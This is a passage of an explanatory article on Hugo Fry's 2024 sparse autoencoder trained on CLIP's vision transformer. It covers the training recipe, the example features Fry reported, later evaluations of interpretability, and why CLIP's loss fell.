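# Hugo Fry's sparse autoencoder on the CLIP vision transformer (2024)

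## What did Hugo Fry test, and how was the sparse autoencoder trained?

At the end of April 2024, Hugo Fry published "Towards Multimodal Interpretability: Learning Sparse Interpretable Features in Vision Transformers" on the forum LessWrong. The post describes an experiment on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Fry trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks another network's internal signals into separate parts, on the signals inside CLIP's image encoder. Researchers had already done this with language models, and Fry wanted to know whether it would work on images too. Fry reported that many of the parts corresponded to things a person could name, such as a country, an era or a television series.

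Fry and Bloom were both in the winter 2023/24 cohort of the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors. Bloom gave Fry time, advice and the training code, and Fry kept several of Bloom's settings. According to the description of *saev*, a later software package for vision models, its code began as a fork (a modified copy) of Fry's, which began as a fork of Bloom's.

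Fry expected advanced AI to be multimodal, able to handle images as well as text, almost by definition. Systems that generate pictures and video, such as DALL-E and Sora, already used vision transformers. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a network, had mostly concentrated on text. If its methods worked only there, they would be a poor safeguard for later systems, so it was worth checking whether they also worked on vision models. A year later, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) still described progress on vision transformers as limited compared with progress on language models. One critic of a similar project objected that interpretability had yet to do anything useful in any domain, so extending it to new ones could hardly be crucial. That objection concerns urgency and doesn't settle whether the methods transfer. Testing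 this also took little effort, since it meant applying a method from text with as few changes as possible and examining the results.

Fry based the study on *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. They then examined how often each entry in the resulting dictionary was active, what activated it, and whether it simply copied a neuron. Fry examined much the same things in CLIP. Rao and colleagues were training an SAE on CLIP at the same time, for the paper *Discover-then-Name* (2024), but they wanted to name the concepts automatically and use them to build image classifiers. Fry and Rao's group did not know of each other's work. Fry had thought the post was the first published use of SAEs on a vision model, and added a note about their paper after finding it.

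### CLIP and its image encoder

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions. One training step takes a batch of N pairs, encodes everything, and computes a similarity score s(i, j) between every image i and every caption j. The loss for image i is

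−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small when the image's own caption scores far above the other N − 1. A mirrored term compares each caption with all the images, and the contrastive loss averages the two. This gives the image encoder a reason to represent whatever people tend to write about pictures, which may be the country or the film as well as the objects in view.

Fry used the version of CLIP whose image encoder is ViT-Large, a vision transformer. The encoder divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The encoder lays these numbers out in a row, multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The encoder also inserts a class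 token, which belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every picture, bringing the total to 257 tokens. *A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a later release for a CLIP model of the same shape, gives the same total.

Laying the pixels out in a row loses their arrangement. Convolutional networks, the older design for vision, process neighbouring pixels together and apply the same filter everywhere in the image. A vision transformer has neither property built in and must learn how pixels relate to each other from its training data.

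The tokens next pass through 24 layers, each with two parts. Attention lets a token collect information from the other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with neurons of its own, then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites a token's vector x. Each adds its output to what is already there (I leave out a rescaling step before each part):

x ← x + attention output
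x ← x + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The class token's residual stream starts with no information about the image, and attention adds information from the patches. After the last layer, CLIP drops the patch tokens and projects only the class token into the embedding space used for both images and captions.

### From neurons to features

At each layer, the class token is a list of 1,024 numbers. Researchers interpreting vision models had mostly studied one neuron at a time, looking for the images that make it respond most. Often these images are a jumble because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

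The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. At most 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in 1,024 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes some interference, which stays small because any one picture involves only a few concepts. Each neuron contributes to many directions and so responds to many concepts. An SAE relies on this hypothesis. If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover that set.

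An SAE does so by rebuilding its input through a hidden layer much wider than the input itself. Write x for the class token's vector. In the form that Bricken and colleagues set out, which Bloom's code took up, the encoder and the decoder are

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Df + b

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. Each column of D is that feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

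L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error rewards a faithful copy. The second term, the L1 penalty, charges for activation, and the coefficient λ sets the price.

This penalty switches some features off altogether rather than just making them all smaller. If a single feature has a direction of length one, and the input contains an amount a of that direction, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. Its minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2, so the penalty removes weak contributions and reduces strong ones by a small constant. The direction's length has to stay fixed, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the direction to match. Bricken and colleagues fixed it at one. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the result as a small set of active features, out of a large pool, that "explains" the activations on any given input.

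The loss rewards accurate copying with few active features, but it does not measure whether those features make sense to people, as researchers hope they will. In a February 2024 post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Discussing the difficulty of training them, Bloom noted that the field has no good measure of interpretability, so it is hard to know when training is improving it. The same problem applies to Fry's SAE, since a low loss could not have shown whether its features meant anything.

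### The recipe

Setting the two projects side by side shows how much Fry carried over from text.

| | Fry | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP ViT-Large | GPT-2 small |
| Input to the SAE | class token, one late layer | text tokens, one SAE for each of 12 layers |
| Width of the vector | 1,024 | 768 |
| Expansion factor | 64 | 32 |
| Features | 65,536 | 24,576 |
| Training data | ImageNet-1k, about 1 million images | OpenWebText, 300 million tokens |
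| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| L1 coefficient λ | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the width of the vector. We can check Fry's dictionary size using a remark about a second, smaller SAE with an expansion factor of 16. Fry found one image that activated 6,458 of its features, or 39.42%, which puts the total at 16,384, or 16 times the vector width of 1,024. The main SAE has four times as many features.

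*Module saev*, the documentation of the package that grew out of Fry's code, places the SAE at the 22nd layer. ViT-Large has 24 layers, so one or two remain after it, depending on whether the count starts from zero. Fry chose a late layer to get more abstract concepts, and the class token to get features that concern the whole image. These choices work well together because, near the end of the network, the class token already holds most of the image information that will be in CLIP's output, though the remaining attention can still add some from the patches. However, a class-token feature for tennis, for example, doesn't show where in the picture the tennis is.

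Using one token per image also keeps the data small. *Module saev* estimates that storing every token at one layer, for all of ImageNet and a smaller vision transformer, takes 723 gigabytes. Storing only the class token takes about five gigabytes, even at ViT-Large's greater width. But a million images then yield only a million training vectors, whereas a language model yields one for every token of text. Fry had about 15 different images for each feature in the dictionary, compared with about 12,000 tokens per feature for Bloom. Fry and readers used to training SAEs on language models were surprised that the experiment worked with so little data. One reader put the normal amount at a thousand times more.

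Fry used the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the L1 coefficient, λ, that *MATS SAE Training*, the guide to Bloom's code, recommends for GPT-2 small. The guide warns that these values will vary for other models. One reason is that the effect of λ depends on the size of the activations. If every activation doubles in size, the squared error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same λ favors sparsity less strongly. Bloom, who credits the observation to Georg Lang, used it to explain why the GPT-2 SAEs became less sparse in later layers, where activations are larger. The same λ may therefore have a different effect on sparsity in CLIP. Fry reported having to adjust the settings very little, which is mild evidence that the method is robust, though other values might have worked better.

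Fry also used warm-up, which means raising the learning rate gradually from a low start. Arthur Conmy, one of Bloom's mentors at MATS, had found that this keeps alive some features that otherwise die early in training. The guide's example for GPT-2 warms up over 5,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each, or some 20 million vectors. That is about twenty times the number of images in ImageNet-1k, so Fry could not have used the same settings without many passes through the images. A reader trying to repeat Fry's run gave the batch size as 128, doubled it, and still expected training to take about a week.

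Fry's recipe also uses ghost gradients to revive dead features. When a feature's input to the ReLU is negative, its activation is zero, and so is the gradient used to update its weights. A feature whose input is negative on every image therefore gets no gradient and stays dead. Ghost gradients add a loss term for features that have been inactive for a long time (5,000 steps in Bloom's case). For these features only, the code replaces the ReLU with an exponential, whose gradient is never zero, and trains them to predict whatever the rest of the SAE has failed to reconstruct.

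Bloom's first version of ghost gradients had a bug. The code applied the ReLU before the exponential, which gives a constant for a dead feature, so the part of the encoder meant to revive the feature received no signal. Bloom's SAEs were still quite good, and after some tests Bloom attributed their low number of dead features partly to the smaller dictionary. Any fork made before the fix would have the same bug, which is a reason to check the code version before crediting ghost gradients for live features.

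The other technique sets the starting value of b, the offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. This offset represents a typical activation, so features only have to describe departures from it. Fry started it at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance, so a few extreme vectors can shift it more. Starting from the geometric median seemed to help Bloom avoid features that are active nearly all the time and mean little. Bloom also found that the offsets in some trained SAEs were closer to the geometric median than to the mean, but thought the mean might have worked just as well as a starting point.

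This was already becoming the older way to train an SAE. In the same month as Fry's post, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues described a new setup at Anthropic in *Update on how we train SAEs*, and called it a significant improvement on the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*. But they had aimed only to lower the loss, which they said was not what they ultimately cared about.

Fry worried most about the choice of dataset. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 image classes, 118 of them kinds of dog by Fry's count, and is much narrower than the internet-scale collection that CLIP learned from. An SAE can only find directions that vary in its training data, so it can't find anything CLIP represents that is absent from ImageNet. Fry would have preferred something like LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, but it was unavailable at the time. Retraining on data of that kind was first on the post's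 list of next steps.

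## What image features did it find, and how strong is the evidence for their meaning?

For each feature, Fry collected the 16 ImageNet photos that activated it most, laid them out in a grid, and named the feature after what the photos seemed to share. The post shows fewer than twenty of these grids, from a dictionary of 65,536 features.

Two features correspond to periods of history, World War I and the 1950s. The World War I grid includes a biplane and the ocean liner SS *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*. Fry thought such features might matter for safety, because knowing how a model represents time could be a first step towards understanding how it makes plans. Other features correspond to France, Turkey and Italy, and a looser one to African animals. The French grid includes the national football kit and a Dassault Rafale fighter jet, and Fry invited readers to check with Google Lens that everything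 in it was French. The Turkish grid includes a yellow school bus. Fry also found features for Harry Potter, Disney and Doctor Who. The Doctor Who grid includes a penguin wearing the scarf that Tom Baker wore in the series.

Some features concern the image itself rather than its subject, such as pixelation or chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes that a lens can leave around edges). A few depend on how things in the picture relate to each other: animals eating other animals, mothers with babies, or the same animal or person repeated several times. Fry also showed features for rain, taxidermy and museum exhibits.

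ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of animals and objects, and none is Italy or Doctor Who. The SAE also never received the class labels. So if Fry named these features correctly, they reflect something CLIP learned from its captioned training images, and the SAE found more than ImageNet's categories.

### The Italy feature

One photo in the Italian grid shows a dog. Fry pointed out that it has a watermark with a web address ending in .it, the Italian domain. Another photo shows Italian writing. The grid also has several ambulances, which Fry attributed to ImageNet.

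That explanation is reasonable. Top-activating images can only come from the dataset, and ImageNet has a class for ambulances but none for Italy. Lettering and markings make an ambulance's country easier to identify than that of most objects, so ambulances could make up a good part of the visibly Italian photos in ImageNet. The grid would then contain many ambulances whether the feature responded only to Italy or partly to ambulances. Measuring the feature's activation on ambulances from other countries could distinguish these possibilities, but Fry did not report such a test. The Harry Potter grid has the same problem with bridges, which Fry also attributed to ImageNet.

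Another possibility is that the feature responds more narrowly to written Italian, rather than to Italy in general. The watermark and the writing are both text, and ambulances usually carry text too. Testing the feature on photos of Italian towns with no writing, and on unrelated pictures with Italian words pasted onto them, would help settle this.

### What sixteen images leave out

Each of Fry's grids shows the sixteen photos that activate a feature most, out of about a million, which is the top 0.0016%. The feature can be active more weakly on thousands of others that the grid leaves out. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for naming the neurons of vision networks, checked how well its descriptions fitted photos with weaker activations. They fitted well for photos from the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations, but in the top 1% and 5% some photos began to show things only slightly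 related to the description. The check used some of the most interpretable neurons, but these were ordinary neurons in convolutional networks, and an SAE feature may keep its meaning over a wider range. Fry's grids can't show whether it does, because even the top 0.1% would be about a thousand photos.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), published two months after Fry's post, covers more of the activation range. It applies SAEs to an older convolutional network and illustrates features with photos at several levels of activation. A similar display for the Italy feature would reveal whether photos that moderately activate it are still Italian or just show ambulances.

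Fry says he chose these features because they were interesting or amusing, and his post doesn't include a count of how many features were clear, vague or meaningless. The examples show that the dictionary contains some very specific and abstract features, but they aren't evidence of what a typical feature is like.

### Feature visualisation

Top-activating images can mislead, because all 16 photos might share some background detail that the feature responds to instead of the subject. To test for this, Fry used software from the company Leap Labs to generate artificial images for four features.

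The technique is called feature visualisation. It usually starts from random pixels. The software runs the image through CLIP and the SAE, reads off the activation fᵢ of the chosen feature, and works out how a small change to each pixel would alter it. It then moves the pixels p a short step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

p ← p + η ∂fᵢ/∂p

where η is the step size. In practice the software also needs some constraint to keep the image from turning into high-frequency noise. No photograph goes into the process, so an object that appears in the result is there because it raised the activation, or at least didn't get in the way.

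The four features were for tennis, border terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches or in foliage. The tennis image contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", which stand for the Association of Tennis Professionals. The letters are good evidence against some simpler interpretations, such as a feature for green courts or white clothing, which would not explain them. CLIP must have learned the association from its own training images, since ImageNet's labels don't mention the ATP.

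The letters don't fix the exact meaning, though, because they suit a feature for professional tennis as well as one for tennis generally. Feature visualisation also looks for the strongest possible activation, so, like the photo grids, it doesn't show what activates a feature weakly. And all four features concern concrete things. The Italy or Harry Potter features would have been a harder test, because the doubt there is whether one abstract idea connects the photos.

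Feature visualisation can also produce images that are hard to interpret, as it sometimes did in *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring the activations of an image classifier. Fry got the method working but found it too sensitive to its settings and too computationally intensive to run on the whole dictionary.

### Guessing the image

Fry's web app includes a game in which the player sees which features are active on a hidden image and guesses what it shows. For example, a player who sees features for tennis and the 1950s could reasonably guess an old photograph of a tennis match.

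A reader of the post thought Fry should have given the game more prominence, and Fry agreed. The reader considered it the only interpretability result that no one could dismiss as cherry-picked, because it showed that the top features for arbitrary images were mostly interpretable. This argument is good, but only up to a point. Fry chose the features shown in the grids, whereas the image determines which features appear in the game, so dull or confusing ones must also appear if they are active. However, rarely active features will still hardly ever appear, so the game mainly tests the frequently active ones.

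Fry published no scores, so the result is an impression, though readers could check it by playing. A scored version could show the player the active features and ask which of, for example, ten photos they came from. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. If the nine wrong photos showed unrelated objects, one obvious feature would be enough to find the answer. Taking them from the same ImageNet class as the hidden photo would test whether the features carry finer detail. The hidden photo should also come from outside the set used for the grids, or it might appear among a feature's own examples. The score would measure how much a person can learn about an image from its features taken together. A player could do well even if several features were polysemantic, because the others would narrow down the answer.

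*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a scored test of explanations for individual features. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, receives an explanation of one feature and two new images, and predicts which image activates the feature more. For each combination of dataset and image encoder, the benchmark uses five image pairs for each of 1,000 features. These are selected at random after a filter removes features that are active too often, dead or nearly dead, or more active on backgrounds. In one condition, the explanation consists of top-activating images with the active patches marked. Other conditions add the least activating images, or reconstructions of the top images with the feature turned up and down. Comparing these conditions can show how much a person misses by looking only at the top images, which Fry's grids do not show.

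### Naming features with CLIP's text encoder

CLIP offers another way to check a feature's meaning, because it places images and captions in one shared space. If a feature stands for border terriers, its direction might end up close to the text "A photo of a border terrier." One of the post's readers asked whether Fry had tried comparing the two. Fry had:

1. Take the feature's encoder direction, the row of E that detects it, and map it directly into the shared space.
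2. Put each ImageNet label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." and run it through the text encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the feature and each sentence. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. Turn the similarities into probabilities and read off the likeliest labels.

Fry reported that the idea "did not work at all". As far as Fry could remember, neither using the decoder direction nor adding the decoder's offset b helped. Fry had spent less than a day on the idea and planned to try again. The reader thought the failure would be somewhat surprising if the features captured what mattered to CLIP, and wanted to know exactly how it had failed, since that might be more informative than a success.

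Meanwhile, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, were naming CLIP features by a very similar comparison, and for them it worked. They took each feature's decoder direction dᵢ and compared it with the text embeddings T(v) of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The closest word became the name:

nameᵢ = the word v with the largest cos(dᵢ, T(v))

The feature names included "turquoise", "sunglasses", "fog" and "asleep". The displayed examples were chosen for high similarity between the feature's direction and the word, and their top images matched the name in four different datasets. The "asleep" feature was active on sleeping animals of several species.

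The most important difference is where the activations came from. Rao and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP's final output, the vector that CLIP compares with captions, so their feature directions were already in the space shared by images and text. Fry's feature directions were in the residual stream one or two layers before the end. Mapping them directly into the shared space skips the remaining attention and MLP steps, which may change a direction substantially before it reaches the output.

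The image encoder is unlikely to be the cause. Although the main experiments in *Discover-then-Name* used a convolutional version of CLIP, its naming method also worked well with ViT-L/14, the kind of encoder Fry used. The limited vocabulary may have contributed. ImageNet's 1,000 labels have no suitable entry for Doctor Who, so that feature could only have received a wrong name. But "border terrier" and "mushroom" are both ImageNet labels, and Fry had a feature for each, so vocabulary can't explain a complete failure. The layer is the most likely explanation. But the two projects also differed in training data and dictionary size, so a proper test would train SAEs at both layers on the same images and name their features from the same word list.

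For earlier layers, one way around the problem is to have a model describe a feature's top images in words. *Case Study Interpreting Manipulating and Controlling CLIP* reports using similar machine labelling for an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings. Labels made from top images have the same weaknesses as those images, whereas a match with the text encoder is independent evidence.

### How good were the automatic names?

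Rao and colleagues tested their feature names on people, using 15 of the 8,192 features in an SAE: five whose directions matched their names well, five moderately and five poorly. For comparison, they included nine entries of CLIP's raw output vector, named by the CLIP-Dissect method. Participants saw 12 top images for each and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. Across 22 responses, the SAE features scored higher on both questions. Ratings for a shared concept fell as the match between direction and name got worse, and some of the poorly matched features seemed to have no concept a person could recognise. The study was small and used an internal survey, but it sampled its features at random, unlike Fry's examples.

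Some features with wrong names were still meaningful. Two features were both named "bridge", but when the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got one of those names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each type. The features themselves stayed the same throughout. Fry's names came from a person looking at photos, without a fixed list, but the Italy feature's name could easily reflect a similar confusion between a place and something typical of it.

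The researchers also used a dataset in which people had labelled scenes with 102 attributes. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of attributes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The SAE features scored 18.3%, while comparing each image directly with the attribute names in CLIP scored 22.0%. This suggests that the names given to the SAE features carried real information, though less than the direct comparison did.

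Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers used the names to change a classifier's behaviour. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds on photos where every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, so it could rely on the background. On a test set where birds and backgrounds no longer went together, it got 82.8% right. The researchers had limited it to five features per class, so they could sort those features by name into bird features ("sparrow", "gull") and others ("forest", "beach"). Keeping only the bird features raised accuracy to 89.4%, while removing them lowered it to 60.8%. Sorting by arbitrary names would be unlikely to have these opposite effects.

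The same group warned that false associations in CLIP would probably carry over into the features. In one of their examples, a "plane" feature is active on a photo of an airport terminal. This resembles the doubt about Fry's ambulances, but here the confusion may lie in CLIP itself, in which case a better dataset for the SAE would not remove it.

### A score for monosemanticity

In 2025, Pach, Karthik and colleagues tested Fry's central claim quantitatively in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. In one setup very close to Fry's, they trained an SAE on ImageNet with an expansion factor of 64, using the class token after layer 22 of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They used a version of the encoder that takes larger images, and a newer kind of SAE that keeps only the largest activations, on average 20 per image, instead of using an L1 penalty.

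Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. For every pair of images n and m, a second encoder, usually DINOv2, provides a cosine similarity sₙₘ. The feature's activations are rescaled so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Writing aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

with both sums over all pairs of different images. A pair counts heavily only if the feature is strongly active on both. Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on two koalas and an ambulance, and zero elsewhere. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ambulance, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5. The score thus includes the weaker activations that Fry's grids leave out.

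Pach and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the score by showing paid raters two grids of 16 top images and asking, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 raters answered 1,000 such questions, with three answers to each question and the majority deciding. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely better than chance, when the two grids' scores were less than 0.1 apart, and 100% when they were more than 0.8 apart.

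The best SAE features scored far above the best raw neurons, which here means single entries of the residual-stream vector. Averages, from the appendix of an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), give a more modest picture. These are the results for layer 22:

| | Raw neurons | SAE, expansion 1 | SAE, expansion 4 | SAE, expansion 64 |
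|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.0135 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Worst score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Average, with CLIP ViT-B as second encoder | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

An SAE with no more features than the original vector has entries does much better, so the gain doesn't come from dictionary size alone. But a score of 0.17 is far below the 0.9 of a feature whose top images were all close-ups of koalas. At an expansion factor of 64, the average feature is much less focused than the best ones. Even the perfect score of 1.00 may mean little, since a feature could reach it by activating on only two nearly identical photos.

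Raw neurons score lower than SAE features partly because SAE features are zero on most images. A raw neuron has some value on every image, and after rescaling, most images will fall well inside its range and not at zero. Nearly all pairs of images then get a substantial weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random photos, whatever the neuron's top images show. The standard deviation across raw neurons at layer 22 is only 0.0003, which fits this explanation. The human ratings partly avoid this problem because raters saw only top images, but the published agreement rates pool raw neurons with SAE features. Fry's own look at the top images of MLP neurons, which seemed to mix unrelated things, is a more direct but informal comparison.

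The score is also least suited to the features that made Fry's post striking. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so it is unlikely to place a dog with a watermark, a page of Italian text and an ambulance close together. A true Italy feature could therefore get a low score, far below that of a feature for close-ups of one dog breed.

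## What do the loss, sparsity and neuron measurements show?

Fry also took several measurements that, unlike reading a feature from its photos, don't depend on a person's judgement. They cover how well the SAE copies CLIP's activations, how many features it needs, how replacing the originals with these copies affects CLIP, and how closely the features resemble CLIP's neurons.

| Measure | Value | Meaning |
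|---|---|---|
| L0 | 26 | number of features active on an average image |
| L1 norm | 13.9 | sum of all feature activations on an average image |
| Mean squared error | 0.0027 | size of the reconstruction error |
| Explained variance | 86% | share of the variation in the activations that the SAE captures |
| Dead features | 0 | features never active on any of 524,288 images |

An average image activates 26 of the 65,536 features, or 0.04%, which is few enough for a person to look through. Dividing 13.9 by 26 gives the mean activation of an active feature, about 0.53. The squared error means little by itself because it depends on how large CLIP's activations are. Explained variance corrects for this by comparing the SAE's error with the error from guessing the average activation x̄ every time:

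explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Fry called the 86% explained variance "definitely lower than I would like". The missing 14% could be noise or could include small differences that CLIP relies on, such as those between two breeds of terrier. Explained variance can't distinguish these cases because it weights a difference by its size.

It is also hard to say what a good figure would be. Gohil, Sheng and Feng note in *ViSAEBench* that there is no standard protocol for comparing vision SAEs. They compared 60 SAEs trained on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size, and most of the variation came from the choice of transformer. A higher or lower figure from an SAE trained on another transformer therefore wouldn't show whether Fry's SAE was well trained.

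### The ultra-low density cluster

The absence of dead features sounds like good news, since dead features waste space in the dictionary. But a feature active on a single image out of 524,288 would count as alive. Fry looked more closely, plotting how often each feature was active, how strongly, and the label entropy of its images. In its simplest form, with p꜀ for the share of the images that belong to ImageNet class c, label entropy is

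H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀

This is 0 if a feature's top 16 images all belong to one class, and ln 16 ≈ 2.77 if each belongs to a different class.

The features formed two groups, and almost all of them were in the group with weak activations. These features were rarely active, and the images that activated them seemed random. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar group, the ultra-low density cluster, in their language-model SAE. The encoder directions in Fry's cluster have very high cosine similarity with each other. This is stronger evidence that the features are meaningless than high label entropy, because the photos for a real Italy feature also come from many classes. Fry concluded that the whole cluster represents a single feature.

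The encoder activates feature i when eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ is above zero, where eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction. If thousands of features have almost the same eᵢ, an image that activates one of them will tend to activate many others. This probably explains the image that activated 6,458 features of Fry's smaller SAE, about 250 times the average of 26. Such images must be rare, because the average would be above 26 if more than one image in 248 activated that many features. But even if only one in a thousand did, those images would contribute about 6 of the 26, so a median would describe a typical image better.

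The main SAE therefore has far fewer than 65,536 useful features. In the smaller SAE, if nearly all of those 6,458 features belong to the cluster, at most about 10,000 of the 16,384 features lie outside it and could be useful. Someone who picked features at random from the main SAE would mostly get features from the cluster, which look nothing like the Doctor Who grid.

Fry's explanation was that ImageNet is too narrow. It has so many dog classes that a general dog feature would be active on more than a tenth of the images. Fry suspected fairly few features could recover most of CLIP's activations on ImageNet, leaving the rest of the dictionary with little to represent. The smaller SAE gave very similar results, which fits this explanation and suggests an expansion factor of 64 was too high.

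Narrow data may not fully explain the cluster, since Bricken and colleagues also found one with text. Ghost gradients could also contribute, because they train all the inactive features on the same leftover error and might turn those features in the same direction. Training another SAE without ghost gradients would test this.

The cluster also makes it less surprising that a million images were enough. If only 5,000 features were useful, for example, there would be 200 images for each instead of 15. One reader suggested another reason, that abstract concepts may become useful sooner in vision than in language. A language model can predict a lot of text from simple patterns, such as which word usually follows another, and vision may have no equally good shortcut. Fry had expected images to be about as complex as text for CLIP, since one model can turn a caption into a picture and another can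 recover the caption from the picture.

### Why did CLIP's loss go down?

Fry also tested the SAE by inserting it into CLIP. Fry captioned each ImageNet photo "A photo of a {label}," the same kind of caption as in the naming attempt. Fry then ran the photos through the image encoder, replacing the class token's activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ before running the remaining layers. The text encoder was unchanged. Finally, Fry computed CLIP's usual contrastive loss on the batch.

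CLIP's loss fell from 1.895 to 1.775 when the autoencoder's imperfect copy replaced the original activation, a change that would normally make a model worse. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability CLIP gives to the correct match, so the typical probability rose from 15.0% (e^−1.895) to 16.9% (e^−1.775). One reader thought the drop in loss was the post's most interesting result, and Fry initially had no explanation for it.

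CLIP with the SAE also had a lower loss than CLIP alone early in training, within 40,000 tokens (one per image), or about 4% of the dataset. By then the SAE had been trained on fewer images than it had features, so whatever lowered the loss probably didn't need a well-trained dictionary.

The reader suggested that the SAE had learned which directions vary on ImageNet and dropped the rest. CLIP represents many things that matter for captions from the wider internet but don't help match an ImageNet photo with its class name, so removing them would leave a cleaner signal for this task. Fry agreed completely. If this explanation is right, the SAE should raise the loss on a broad set of photos with their original captions, because the dropped information would matter there.

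Fry's choice of captions may have strengthened the effect. Two border terrier photos in the same batch have identical captions, and the half of the loss that matches captions to images is lowest when both photos fit that caption equally well. An SAE can therefore lower the loss by removing the differences between the two photos. With the photos' original captions, some of those differences would help to match each photo to its own caption.

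Fry offered a second explanation but admitted it was "very hand-wavy". CLIP may place similar classes, such as the dog breeds or the 18 kinds of primate, very close together, and these classes may account for much of the loss. The SAE adds random error, which on average would push their representations slightly apart and make them easier to distinguish. As evidence, Fry said the dog features had much higher label entropy than features for other classes, with many breeds among their top images.

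Random error alone should not lower the loss, though. The contrastive loss is a convex function of the similarity scores, so errors that average to zero should raise it on average. The errors would also need a systematic effect, such as making CLIP less confident by shrinking the differences between its scores. If CLIP is often confidently wrong about dog breeds, lower confidence would reduce the loss without helping it choose the right breed. Measuring accuracy alongside the loss would show whether this happened.

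The mixed dog features are also inconclusive. They suggest that the SAE has trouble separating breeds, which should make breed captions harder to match. But Fry found a separate feature for border terriers, so the SAE preserved at least some breed information.

The 2025 paper on Prisma, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, cites Fry's result and reports similar measurements for CLIP-B/32, a smaller CLIP model. Its loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct ImageNet class. At the last layer, the original model's loss was 6.7622. A class-token SAE that keeps only the k largest activations lowered it to 6.7578, while a plain ReLU SAE, closer to Fry's, raised it to 6.7853. The ReLU SAE explained 65% of the variance with an average of 386 active features, so it was less accurate and much less sparse than Fry's. The accompanying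 text is inconsistent about which sets of SAEs lower the loss, so the individual figures are a better guide.

These changes are very small, and the losses are surprisingly high for a model that is good at recognising ImageNet classes. Giving all 1,000 classes the same probability would produce a loss of ln 1000 = 6.908, only slightly worse than the original model's. One possible reason is that the calculation left out CLIP's usual scale factor, which multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before they are turned into probabilities. If the correct caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the others 0.15, the loss without this factor is about 6.908 − 0.15 = 6.758, close to the published figures. Confirming this inference would require checking the code.

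If this is right, Prisma's cross-entropy mostly measures the average gap in similarity between the correct caption and the others. Making CLIP less confident would shrink that gap and raise the loss, so lower confidence couldn't explain the improvement with the top-k SAE. That slightly favours the idea that the SAE removes irrelevant information. But the gap grew by only about 0.004, and the SAE most like Fry's shrank it, so Prisma's results don't confirm that an SAE of Fry's type improves CLIP.

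### Do the features copy CLIP's neurons?

An SAE would be of little use if its features just copied individual neurons. Fry checked this for the features outside the ultra-low density cluster. An active MLP neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. For each feature, Fry recorded the highest cosine similarity between the feature's encoder direction and any neuron's output vector in the MLP just before the SAE.

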